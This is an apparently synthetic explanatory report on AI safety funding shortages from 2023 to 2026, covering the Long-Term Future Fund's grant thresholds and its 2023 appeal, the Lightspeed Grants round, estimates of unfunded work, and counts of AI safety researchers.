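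The effect of ChatGPT, which made AI a subject of everyday conversation, is even harder to isolate. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so either event could have caused a rise in applications over the following months. The direct evidence is anecdotal. One person who replied to Wentworth had been "really stunned" at a London conference by how many skilled people were moving into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

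Karnofsky's figures give a rough idea of how much demand for funding may have mattered. He expected longtermist funding to be "flat or up" in the coming years, even though only 55 per cent of past spending would have cleared the new bar. To spend the same amount under that bar, Open Philanthropy would have needed about 1.8 times as much work that met the old one (1 ÷ 0.55). Some of the extra work would have been work FTX had funded, and some would have been new.

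But this was a forecast for all longtermist causes, and Open Philanthropy's AI grants actually fell in 2023. The evidence for a loss of supply is much stronger, because it comes from grant records and Open Philanthropy's review of its own spending. Growth in demand probably made the shortage considerably worse, but nobody measured by how much.

### When did people notice?

In July 2023 Wentworth wrote that the situation had reversed "within the past month or two". He was not a grantmaker and said he was relying mostly on word of mouth. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF could not fund every grant it wanted to make. He did not know whether the shortage would last. In the meantime, he suggested that applicants ask for less, and he thought grants for recruiting and training beginners now made much less sense.

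Several people agreed with him about the shortage but not about when it began. One dated it to the collapse of FTX, and another thought it had lasted "several months at least". Someone speaking for the LTFF confirmed that the fund could use more money, without giving a date.

Karnofsky's announcements support the earlier date, since Open Philanthropy had stopped making most new longtermist commitments in November and was applying a higher bar by January. But many researchers would not have felt the change immediately. Some were still living on grants they had received in 2022, and others learned how competitive funding had become only when decisions from the large 2023 grant rounds came out. Wentworth had an LTFF grant at the time, so he may not have needed to look for money since the collapse.

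## How did the Long-Term Future Fund decide which small grants to make?

Many people who needed a grant in 2023 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), because it considered almost any longtermist project and took applications all year. From March 2022 to March 2023 it made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600. Its managers believed that no other longtermist or effective altruist funder had made as many small grants in that time. They explained how they chose grants in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which the fund published in August 2023 to show donors what their money would fund.

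### From application to score

Each application went to one of the fund's managers, called the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The grant was made if the average score was above the fund's threshold.

As in the SFF's process, one enthusiastic manager could outweigh lukewarm colleagues. If the threshold is 2.5, a project with scores of 5, 2 and 1 is funded because its average is 2.67, but a project that all three managers score at 2 is not. This suited the managers, who leaned towards making a grant when one of them was very excited and the others were more neutral. Their reasoning, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, was that individual excitement is more likely than general agreement to identify the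 few projects that have a very large effect.

They also described a disagreement over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers looked at it closely and were not convinced it met the bar. Some managers worried that the group was spreading itself too thin, since it was involved in about 15 projects. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

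Few applications got that much attention. When a reader asked in September 2023 how many people rated each one, Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, said two or three. Oliver Habryka said that one manager evaluated the vast majority and the fund's chair then checked the result. The two answers roughly agree if the chair counts as the second person. The "average" for a typical application may therefore have been little more than one person's score. Another manager, Daniel Eth, added that more people tended to score applications that were close to the threshold, or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

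Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and scored the obvious cases less carefully. Their scores were not estimates of how much good a dollar would do. One manager guessed that they did explicit calculations for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Another preferred to compare each application with a grant that was only just worth making, asking, for example, whether a project that cost three times as much would do more good than three such grants.

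The fund's managers sometimes compared an applicant with others. Gabriel Mukobi, who had started Stanford's AI alignment group, asked for help with tuition for a master's degree there. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions, and they were unsure about paying for master's degrees at all. But they thought he was better at setting his own direction than the median MATS graduate, and gave him $40,680.

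Fund managers usually set stipends using a guideline of 70 per cent of what the applicant could earn elsewhere. They disagreed about how to apply this to doctoral students, whose ordinary stipends are much lower than company salaries.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, wrote that managers had very little time and so relied on their personal networks, which made known applicants "much more likely to be funded". She thought the lack of time also pushed the fund towards individuals, since a new organisation with a large budget takes longer to assess. Kagan was replying to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), in which Asya Bergal announced that she was stepping down as chair in August 2023. This is one insider's account, and the fund published no figures that would test it, but it fits what Bergal and Habryka wrote about how overstretched the managers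 were.

### The rising threshold

| Period | Score needed |
|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 |
| August 2023 | 2.9 |

The managers calculated that raising the threshold by half a point, to 2.5, would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming that they scored applications consistently over time.

The scores mean little outside the fund, but Linch tried to compare its funding standard with Open Philanthropy's. In 2021 and 2022, the LTFF had aimed for roughly the same standard. By the summer of 2023, he thought the LTFF's marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, because the LTFF was so short of cash that it was rejecting the kind of projects Open Philanthropy would still fund. He was raising money for the LTFF at the time, but he expected the typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy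 to agree.

### How many applicants succeeded?

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | over 1,000 | over 300 | about 30% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | | | 19% |

Before the shortage, people cited a still higher acceptance rate of around 50 per cent. It excluded desk rejections, which are applications the fund turned down without a full evaluation because they had little to do with its purpose, such as requests from animal shelters. A fund that receives 100 applications, desk-rejects 40 and makes 30 grants has accepted 30 per cent of all applications but half of those it fully evaluated. The rate that excluded desk rejections was the better guide to an alignment researcher's chances, but the fund did not regularly publish it.

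The 19 per cent figure covers the months when the bar was at its highest, whereas for about eight of the twelve months to March 2023 applicants needed only a 2.0. The higher bar probably explains much of the fall from 30 per cent, but an increase in irrelevant applications would also have lowered the rate. Total applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

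### What would more money have bought?

In August 2023 Linch and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, used the scores to work out which projects depended on further donations:

1. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score.
2. He added up their costs, starting with the highest score, to find how much money the fund would need to reach each point on the list.
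3. He divided the applications into five tiers according to that running total.
4. He and Linch picked some at random from each tier, and Linch altered and blended them into fictional examples.

| Money for six months | Threshold | An example of what the fund could add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year for a theoretical computer scientist with a doctorate to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
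| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science graduate to try a different kind of alignment research, after an earlier grant led to no substantial results ($85,000) |
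| $10 million | below 2.0 | A doctoral student's trip to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think particularly important ($2,000) |

The tiers are cumulative. With $1.2 million, for example, the fund could have paid for the first two tiers and $200,000 of the third. It had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, and its target was $5 million, so the third tier is the best guide to what it was asking donors to fund. The fourth tier would not have restored an earlier level of spending. While its threshold was 2.0, the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications scored above that threshold.

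Linch also described a common kind of application near the funding threshold. The applicant is finishing a degree at a leading university or has just graduated, and wants six to twelve months' pay for a research project. A well-known researcher may be mentoring them and keen on the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has shown some interest in the subject and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Linch thought the median application of this kind would have scored a little under 2.5. The fund would have accepted it before November 2022 and narrowly rejected it afterwards.

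Linch and Parikh acknowledged several weaknesses in the exercise. Managers had scored carefully only near the threshold, so the order of applications far above or below it was unreliable. This makes the first tier the least trustworthy. The first tier was also unrealistic, since many managers would probably have quit if they had only $100,000 to give away. The short descriptions left out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, although that knowledge had strongly influenced the scores. The final ranking probably did not match any single manager's views.

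A reader also pointed out that Linch and Parikh had given every grant in a tier the same chance of being chosen as an example, whatever its size, but a donor wants to know what a dollar buys. The middle 90 per cent of the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 to $169,000, so a few examples chosen this way could easily misrepresent where most of the money went.

### Later lists of borderline grants

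In November 2023 the fund published ten more fictional cases, this time all narrow rejections, for grants of between $7,000 and $130,000. In one, an applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which had placed in the top three of a competition at a leading conference, and a smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well. In another, a software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000 to retrain for a technical safety job.

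These applicants sound stronger than the typical borderline candidate from August, but the managers had picked the most promising of their recent rejections. By the spring of 2024 the fund had lowered its bar again, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to view the November list as grants it would now narrowly accept.

A third list from the Long-Term Future Fund, published by the end of 2024, has nine cases costing between $6,000 and $175,000. The cheapest would let someone with a full-time job in industry spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. The most expensive would pay for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The fund narrowly accepted some of the cases and narrowly rejected others, but it did not say which, and this frustrated at least one reader.

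Both lists include cases outside technical alignment. Six of the ten cases in November's list involve technical research or training for it, and they account for about three-quarters of the money. In the third list, four of the nine cases do, and they account for just over half of the money. The rest would go to policy work, biosecurity, resilience to nuclear war and recruitment. These samples are small and fictionalised, but they suggest that a donor who cared only about technical alignment should have discounted the fund's appeals somewhat.

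### Separation from Open Philanthropy

The LTFF spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023. On 3 July it had $992,871 left. The managers temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants above their threshold. They did not always tell the applicants. One person who applied at the end of April emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing until a manager apologised in a public reply.

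The fund was also about to lose its most dependable funder, Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40 per cent of its funding in 2022 and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

In August EA Funds announced that it would become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Bergal would step down, and Parikh would stop meeting regularly with Zabel. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 others donated over the next six months, up to $3.5 million for the LTFF. It would not match very large donors, such as anyone who gave more than $20 million a year to the wider field, because that could leave the fund dependent on the same few people.

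According to Parikh, Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the changes. Both sides hoped small projects would rely less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The match also dealt with a problem for donors. Linch and calebp explained that under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a dollar less and spend it elsewhere.

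A commenter, Michael St. Jules, suggested a less flattering explanation: Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for funding, and perhaps the LTFF no longer met it, so the match was a generous way to end support. Zabel's statement is consistent with this. She wrote that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, though she also said that the fund had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across. Some support did continue. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) records another $602,000 for EA Funds' running costs, awarded in January 2025.

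### The $4.1 million shortfall

On 29 August 2023 Linch and calebp (the latter is Parikh) appealed to the public for money. They set out what the LTFF needed for the next six months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' operating costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
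| Open Philanthropy's match for those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |

Open Philanthropy would match donations only up to a limit of $3.5 million. Without that limit, the public would have needed to give only a third of the shortfall, about $1.4 million. The donations that Parikh already expected would use up $1.4 million of the match, leaving $2.1 million. That was enough to match the next $1.05 million from the public, for a total of $3.15 million. Donors would have to give the last $0.95 million without any match, so they needed to give about $2 million more than usual.

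A slightly earlier announcement from EA Funds put the shortfall lower, at $3.84 million, and said that another $1.27 million from donors would fill it. But this would have required Open Philanthropy to contribute about $4 million, half a million over its limit. Within that limit, donors would have needed to give about $1.8 million. The $200,000 for operating costs accounts for most of the difference between that amount and the $2 million in the later appeal.

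Both calculations assume a threshold of 2.5. With a threshold of 2.9, the fund would have approved fewer grants and the shortfall would have been smaller, but the projects would have been just as worthwhile. The target of $1 million a month was reasonable, since the fund had been spending that much in the spring. The shortfall covers only this fund and includes its work on subjects other than AI.

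Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately would be as useful to the fund as $140 in three months. Tyler Maule, a donor, found this hard to believe. He suggested that if the managers expected several million dollars by the end of the year, they could borrow against it. They could also pay half of each grant immediately and the rest later, since many grants were stipends spread over six to twelve months. Eth replied that the extra money would pay for more grants rather than larger ones, and that promising to pay applicants later would create many problems. Linch thought borrowing was possible if donors made firm commitments. Parikh said the figure was mostly a gut feeling, and donors had good reason not to take it literally.

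By 13 September the appeal had raised about $1.1 million in donations and very reliable promises, which matching funds increased to $3.3 million. Linch wrote that the LTFF was no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months. It could now spend about $550,000 a month, enough to fund every project in the $1 million tier and about half of those in the $5 million tier, but this was still $450,000 a month below its target.

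By 21 December donors had used up the whole match, which means they had given at least $1.75 million. Open Philanthropy's share brought the total to at least $5.25 million, about 85 per cent of what the fund wanted, with more than a month to go.

### Slow decisions

Besides being short of money, the fund was slow to answer some applicants. The median wait from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few people waited far longer. Bergal partly blamed herself. She still thought that her switch to year-round applications had led to better grants, but it meant that managers with other jobs had to keep track of hundreds of separate deadlines. Most managers worked on the fund three to ten hours a week. As managers left and newcomers replaced them, Bergal had to check more of the work herself, and she wrote that the fund had gone from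 a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The shortage of money made the delays worse. Managers held some applications while they waited for donations and tried to interest other funders in the projects. According to Eth, they also spent longer on borderline cases, because each grant they made now meant forgoing a better one than before.

Ryan Carey, who commented on the managers' answers to readers in September 2023, thought the fund was malfunctioning severely. The website still promised a decision within eight weeks, and he understood that applicants might have to send several emails after that deadline to find out what was happening. Parikh objected that Open Philanthropy and other funders were not clearly faster. Another commenter, who had raised money for conventional nonprofits, guessed that two months was quicker than 80 per cent of institutional funders. Linch,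 however, thought Carey's criticism was very fair. Giving applicants more accurate expectations would have taken almost no money or staff time, even in a year when both were short, and both managers accepted that the fund should have done so.

### After the crisis

The funding bar peaked in about September 2023. By the time of the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, it had returned to roughly its level of early 2023. Over those eleven months the fund paid out $5.36 million, or about $490,000 a month, less than half the rate Linch and Parikh had called ideal. This average includes the months when managers were holding grants back, so the fund was probably spending faster by the end.

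Zhang and colleagues also gave an early indication of what some of the small grants had achieved. For two years the fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months, and it had also supported his collaborator Hoagy Cunningham. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic later published similar work, which caused considerable excitement, and Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. A senior figure in technical AI safety strongly disputed the implied comparison, arguing that Anthropic's results were much more valuable because only they gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle the matter.

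Other funders had become interested in interpretability research, so the LTFF raised its bar for grants in that area, partly to encourage work on other approaches.

### Closure and a successor

On 11 August 2026 the managers announced they were closing the fund. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh said the fund still had about $3.7 million and gave several reasons for closing it.

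By 2026, several other funders had programmes that made many grants for technical research and career changes, which had not been the case when the LTFF began. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors choose projects together.

Legal and administrative trouble was another reason. EA Funds had rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, after several years apart. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* had acknowledged that this would concentrate decisions in one organisation, but argued that better coordination and stability justified it. Parikh thought the merged organisation suited the LTFF poorly, because many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy, which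 carried the most legal risk for CEA. He found himself limiting which grants he would consider to suit CEA's operations. He thought its caution was reasonable, but did not want to work under it.

The managers decided not to pass the LTFF's name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected their own judgement. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, with much of it to go through Lightcone Commons. Habryka, who was helping to direct the money, had founded that platform. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but a commenter noted a greater concern than fees: the field was so small that managers would often be judging friends and former colleagues.

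The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on the same day. It mainly funds work on technical AI safety and AI governance, and no longer covers biosecurity or nuclear risk unless AI is involved. Like the LTFF, it accepts applications at any time from individuals and new organisations. Its grants will typically be under $150,000.

The new fund differs most in who makes the decisions. Bergal and Kagan had both concluded in 2023 that part-time managers were a poor fit for so many applications. Parikh accepted that full-time staff were better at getting through small grants, but thought they lost touch with the work they were judging and were less likely to spot an important idea that others had overlooked. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation. It is hiring a full-time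 colleague for him, and Parikh is an adviser.

Lundin's team has made quick, reliable answers a top priority, but it has not yet promised a response time and warned that decisions would be slower at first. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after assessing it in 2023, but has not yet assessed the new fund, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page. The new fund's first quarterly report, with figures on its performance, is due before the end of 2026.

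## How much fundable work went unfunded?

Suppose a fund receives requests for $10 million. Its staff judge that $3 million of this meets their usual bar, and they have $2 million to give. The fund's shortfall is $1 million, because it would have turned down the other $7 million even if it had more money.

shortfall = cost of the projects above the bar − money paid

Funders can look up how much applicants requested and how much was paid out. The total cost of the projects good enough to fund is harder to find, because someone has to carefully evaluate projects that the fund can't afford anyway. For 2023, the best evidence on all three amounts comes from Lightspeed Grants, a single large funding round held that summer.

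### How the Lightspeed round worked

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, opened the round in June 2023. Its head, Oliver Habryka, was also an LTFF manager and had worked on grants for the SFF. He thought applicants waited too long for answers, partly because donors played "donor-chicken", each holding back to see whether another would pay first.

According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, an application would take an hour or two, and an answer would come within 60 days. Applicants could ask for an answer within 14 days from people who could each approve a grant alone, and more than 200 did.

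The initial budget was $5 million, and applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. About five evaluators valued the projects much as the SFF's recommenders did, and an algorithm kept them from paying for the same thing twice:

1. Each evaluator received a budget from the donors and spent it as if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators had paid for the same part of a project, they split the cost. If four evaluators each gave a project the same $1,000, each got $750 back.
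3. The evaluators spent their refunds on the projects they liked next best, and the process repeated until there was almost nothing left to refund.

The donors could change how much they gave after seeing the evaluations.

### How large was the gap?

Lightspeed received about 600 applications. The applicants' default requests totaled about $150 million, an average of $250,000 each, and their maximum requests totaled about $350 million. Neither total is a good measure of need, partly because they differ so much for the same projects, and partly because a short application form encourages people to submit projects they doubt anyone will fund.

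In a reply to *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, an August 2023 forum post, Habryka said he had identified $15 million to $20 million in grants that he would have made by the standard he had used for earlier SFF rounds and for the LTFF. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million of the same quality. He expected Lightspeed to pay out between $5 million and $10 million.

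Lightspeed's grants came to $9.62 million in the end, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which published them alongside its own. About $450,000 of that overlapped with emergency grants the same recipients had already received, so the amount of new money was slightly lower.

| What counts as above the bar | Cost | Left unfunded | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants Habryka identified | $15–20 million | $5.4–10.4 million | 48–64% |
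| Those plus what he might have found | $20–30 million | $10.4–20.4 million | 32–48% |

By Habryka's standard, Lightspeed funded between a third and two-thirds of the work that deserved money, and left between about $5 million and $20 million of it unfunded. For comparison, the three major funders spent about $80 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

The true gap may have been smaller. The SFF chose its grants after Lightspeed did, and about $3.9 million of Tallinn's money in that round went to ten organisations that Lightspeed had also funded. For example, Timaeus, an alignment research group, got $29,400 from Lightspeed and $426,000 from the SFF. If all of the $3.9 million went to work that Habryka had counted, the lowest estimate of the gap would fall from $5.4 million to about $1.5 million. It would fall further if the SFF also funded projects that Lightspeed had rejected outright.

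The gap could also have been larger. The calculation assumes that Habryka would have approved every grant Lightspeed made, but he was one of several evaluators. If $2 million went to projects he would have rejected, $2 million more of the work he favoured went unfunded.

Not all of this work was technical alignment research either. Lightspeed also welcomed projects on dangerous pathogens and on the reasoning of important decision-makers. Grants for litigation, policy, campaigning, biosecurity and three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism come to about $1.9 million, a fifth of the total. The list also includes $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition. If the unfunded work had a similar mix, technical alignment accounted for at most about four-fifths of the gap.

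Habryka was looking for more donors at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise how much good work was going unfunded. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* used a model to estimate the high-quality requests at only $2 million to $3 million, which the original $5 million would have covered easily. But this estimate is much weaker than Habryka's, because the model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, which is compatible with almost any view, including his.

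Lightspeed's two tranches of grants also suggest that its original budget was too small. The first gave about $5.7 million to 68 recipients. The second added about $4 million, of which roughly half went to 27 recipients who had received nothing from the first, including $86,000 for an interpretability project, and the rest increased earlier grants. The donors could see the evaluations and chose to pay nearly twice the original budget, though this doesn't prove that every addition would have met Habryka's bar.

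### Did only 3 per cent of applicants have a chance?

One applicant, after receiving a rejection email with the totals, concluded that Lightspeed could fund only about 3 per cent of applications. The applicant had divided the $5 million budget by the $150 million requested, which gives the share of requested dollars that Lightspeed could cover. The share of applications would be the same only if the average grant were as large as the average request, $250,000. In that case, $5 million would have paid for 20 of the 600 projects.

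Lightspeed's grants were much smaller than that. The published list contains 95 grants, with an average of about $101,000 and a median of about $55,000. Those 95 grants represent roughly 16 per cent of applications, five times the applicant's figure. Some recipients probably got only part of what they requested, since a few received $1,000 in a round that invited requests of $5,000 or more.

| Measure | Share |
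|---|---|
| Original budget as a share of default requests | 3.3% |
| Final amount as a share of default requests | 6.4% |
| Final amount as a share of maximum requests | 2.7% |
| Grants as a share of applications | about 16% |

None of these four shares measures the shortfall. Another 10,000 hopeless applications would have lowered all of them sharply without changing how much good work went unfunded.

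### What other funders reported

The Nonlinear Network, another new source of money, also received many applications that spring. Applicants could submit a single application for about 50 donors to read (Nonlinear, 2023), and could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million. A representative later put the number of applications at about 500. That number is of little use for estimating a shortfall without knowing how much the donors paid and how much they would have liked to pay. Each donor also had their own idea of what was worth funding, so the network had no single standard for fundable work.

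The LTFF's figures are more useful. In September 2023, Linch reported a gap of $450,000 a month, which would come to $2.7 million over six months.

Manifund, which had begun a regranting programme that year, reported 60 requests in a month. It had committed $670,000 of its initial $1.9 million. Its representative guessed that Manifund could productively distribute another $1 million immediately, or $10 million by the end of the year.

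Manifund's representative explained that regrantors tend to find projects to suit the size of their budgets, so the larger Manifund figure was not a count of good applications waiting for money. Someone with $50,000 might fund a researcher they already know, while someone with $500,000 might persuade several people to start new projects. More money would therefore have led to more work above the bar, as well as paying for it. A backlog of applications leaves out work that researchers would have proposed if they had expected funding.

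### Why these gaps don't add up to a total

Adding the figures from Lightspeed ($5–20 million), the LTFF ($2.7 million) and Manifund ($10 million) to get a total of $18–33 million would be misleading, mainly because people applied to several funders at once. Suppose a researcher asks three funds for the same $80,000, all three think the project is good enough, and one pays. If the other two each record $80,000 of good work they couldn't afford, their combined shortfall is $160,000, although the researcher needs no more money.

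People commonly applied to more than one funder, and the funders encouraged it. Nonlinear invited people to paste in an application they had already written and to apply while they waited for answers elsewhere. Habryka agreed that it was reasonable for someone waiting to hear from the LTFF to try Lightspeed too. He also thought it was worthwhile to apply to both Lightspeed and the SFF, because different people would judge the applications.

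According to Nonlinear's representative, most of its applicants had not applied to other effective altruist funders such as the LTFF, so counting only the largest round would leave out many people. Finding the real total would require matching applications by name across all the funders and checking who was eventually paid.

Funders also gave money to one another. Lightspeed awarded $197,659 to the LTFF, so the work Lightspeed considered worth funding may have included work the LTFF lacked the money to fund.

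The funders also had different standards for what counted as fundable, so one could consider a project an unfunded opportunity while another considered it a correct rejection. Habryka based his figure on his personal judgement after limited time with the applications, whereas the LTFF's depended on managers' scores. The LTFF estimated a future monthly gap, Lightspeed estimated the gap for a batch of applications it had already received, and Manifund forecast what it could spend by December.

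Lightspeed's range is the best dollar estimate for 2023, but the shortfall for the whole field could be higher or lower. The range leaves out people who applied only to other funders or had given up applying, and it includes some projects that other funders later supported.

### The plea for regular figures

*A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes how its author spent about six months trying to decide whether to continue doing alignment research or to earn money and donate it. Several people offered advice, but none mentioned that the field was short of money. Meanwhile, the researcher overestimated the chance of getting a grant and started a project before the funding was confirmed, and the funding fell through.

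Other people heard that money was plentiful even after FTX's collapse. When Nonlinear launched its network in the spring of 2023, it told readers that funders wanted more applications and that many funders accepted over half of them. Large funders had told one commenter several times that everything in AI safety that should be funded already was.

The researcher proposed a template that a funder could fill in every month or few months:

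- the number of requests received and their total cost
- how much the funder expected to pay
- how much it would pay if it had more money
- whether it expected its budget to change

The shortfall is the third item minus the second. The researcher knew that grantmakers were overworked and would have been happy with something as short as "oof, we're REALLY funding constrained".

Habryka and the Manifund representative both replied to the plea with numbers, which is how Habryka's estimate became public. The LTFF published its appeal for donations three weeks later, but the plea probably didn't prompt it, because someone speaking for the fund had said in July that it was already preparing an explanation of its needs.

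These replies were useful but irregular, and they fit the researcher's complaint that the best information tended to appear in scattered comments that the people who needed it might never see. An applicant deciding whether to leave a job would have benefited most from a figure published before the decision.

A second Lightspeed round would have provided another estimate to compare with Habryka's first, but when asked later whether Lightspeed would run again, he answered "Probably not". In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that the biggest obstacle to improving how donors distribute money had been Lightcone's own lack of money. Its annual spending had fallen from $8 million to about $3 million. He had not felt comfortable seeking a Lightspeed grant for Lightcone, because Lightcone ran the programme.

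### Signs of unfunded work after 2023

Later evidence about the SFF suggests that good applications continued to outnumber the available grants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2021 he found few great opportunities and had enough money for every good use he found. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), he described "an embarrassment of riches", with better applications than in 2021 and more than twice as many. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* reported still more strong applications, many from organisations outgrowing what the SFF could support.

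Mowshowitz gave no dollar figure for the gap, and his standards may have changed between rounds. Still, comparing one evaluator's experience over several years avoids some of the problems of comparing different people's standards. Competition for Tallinn's money was greater in the later rounds, but those rounds covered more than alignment research, so they don't show how much of the competition came from technical projects.

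In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn reported that his donations had funded $51 million in grants in 2024, up from about $44 million the year before. But he described SFF money as "getting ridiculously contested" and wanted to help applicants raise funds more widely.

The SFF came closer to fulfilling the 2023 plea when it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. It used its evaluators' judgements to simulate larger budgets, including one with an extra $5 million, and listed the grants that would result. Another donor could use this list to find the next projects in line without repeating all the evaluation.

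The SFF chose the extra $5 million before running the simulation, so the figure was not an estimate of the total shortfall. To measure the shortfall, the SFF would have had to keep increasing the budget until the next grant fell below a fixed bar, and its evaluators would have had to judge the weaker applications carefully.

A better grantmaking system, like a larger budget, could fund more of the best work. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another SFF evaluator guessed that the fund's grants probably produced more than half the value that a better system could have produced with the same money. That rough guess leaves room for substantial improvement. If a better system would have chosen different projects, some good work went unfunded because the SFF spent its money elsewhere.

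## How many capable researchers had no funded place?

The dollar figures leave out people who never wrote a proposal. For example, an engineer at Google who wanted a job in alignment research but not a six-month grant would not appear in any funder's records. Counting people instead of projects could include this engineer, but it requires estimating both how many places the field had and how many people could have filled them. Several people have estimated the number of places. There is one well-known guess at how many people could have filled them, from September 2023, and some other evidence that helps to test it.

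### How many people had a place?

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese counted 277 people doing full-time technical research in September 2022, which he rounded to 300. He treated two people working half-time as one.

McAleese listed 21 organisations and university groups and estimated the size of each from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. The largest entry, 80 people, covered everyone else, including independent researchers, students and participants in programmes such as MATS. For this group he first used the number of authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. A reader pointed out that about half of that year's leading authors worked at organisations already on the list, so he went through the authors one at a time. Many of the 80 probably had a grant or a studentship rather than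 a job.

His range was 99 to 558, the sums of his low guesses and his high ones. Other estimates from the time were mostly lower. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about ten groups with ten researchers each. 80,000 Hours' *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* at first estimated that 300 people worked on AI x-risk, about 200 of them in technical roles, but raised its estimate in December 2022.

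McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, three years after his first count. One version of his table lists 620 technical researchers and another lists 604. Doubling in three years means growing by about 26 per cent a year, which would put the number of technical researchers at about 380 in September 2023.

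Readers gave several reasons to think the 2025 count was too low. It listed 15 people at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. These figures seemed low, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had measured the staff of AI safety organisations and so had missed university researchers who do similar work under another name, and McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that his figures for earlier years had risen between the two counts, apparently because he kept discovering existing groups he had missed. If that pattern continued, the 2025 total might need to rise by another 50 to 100 per cent.

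Some of that rise comes instead from how McAleese counted staff in the 2025 version. He gave each organisation its current staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes his curve for past growth unreliable, but it doesn't affect the totals for 2022 and 2025. Since most of the other corrections would raise the estimate, 380 is more likely to be too low for 2023 than too high.

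The disagreement was still going on in May 2026. A commenter on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 people, technical and non-technical together. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the figure was probably an underestimate, because McAleese had missed company staff and academics.

### Two to twenty people for every place

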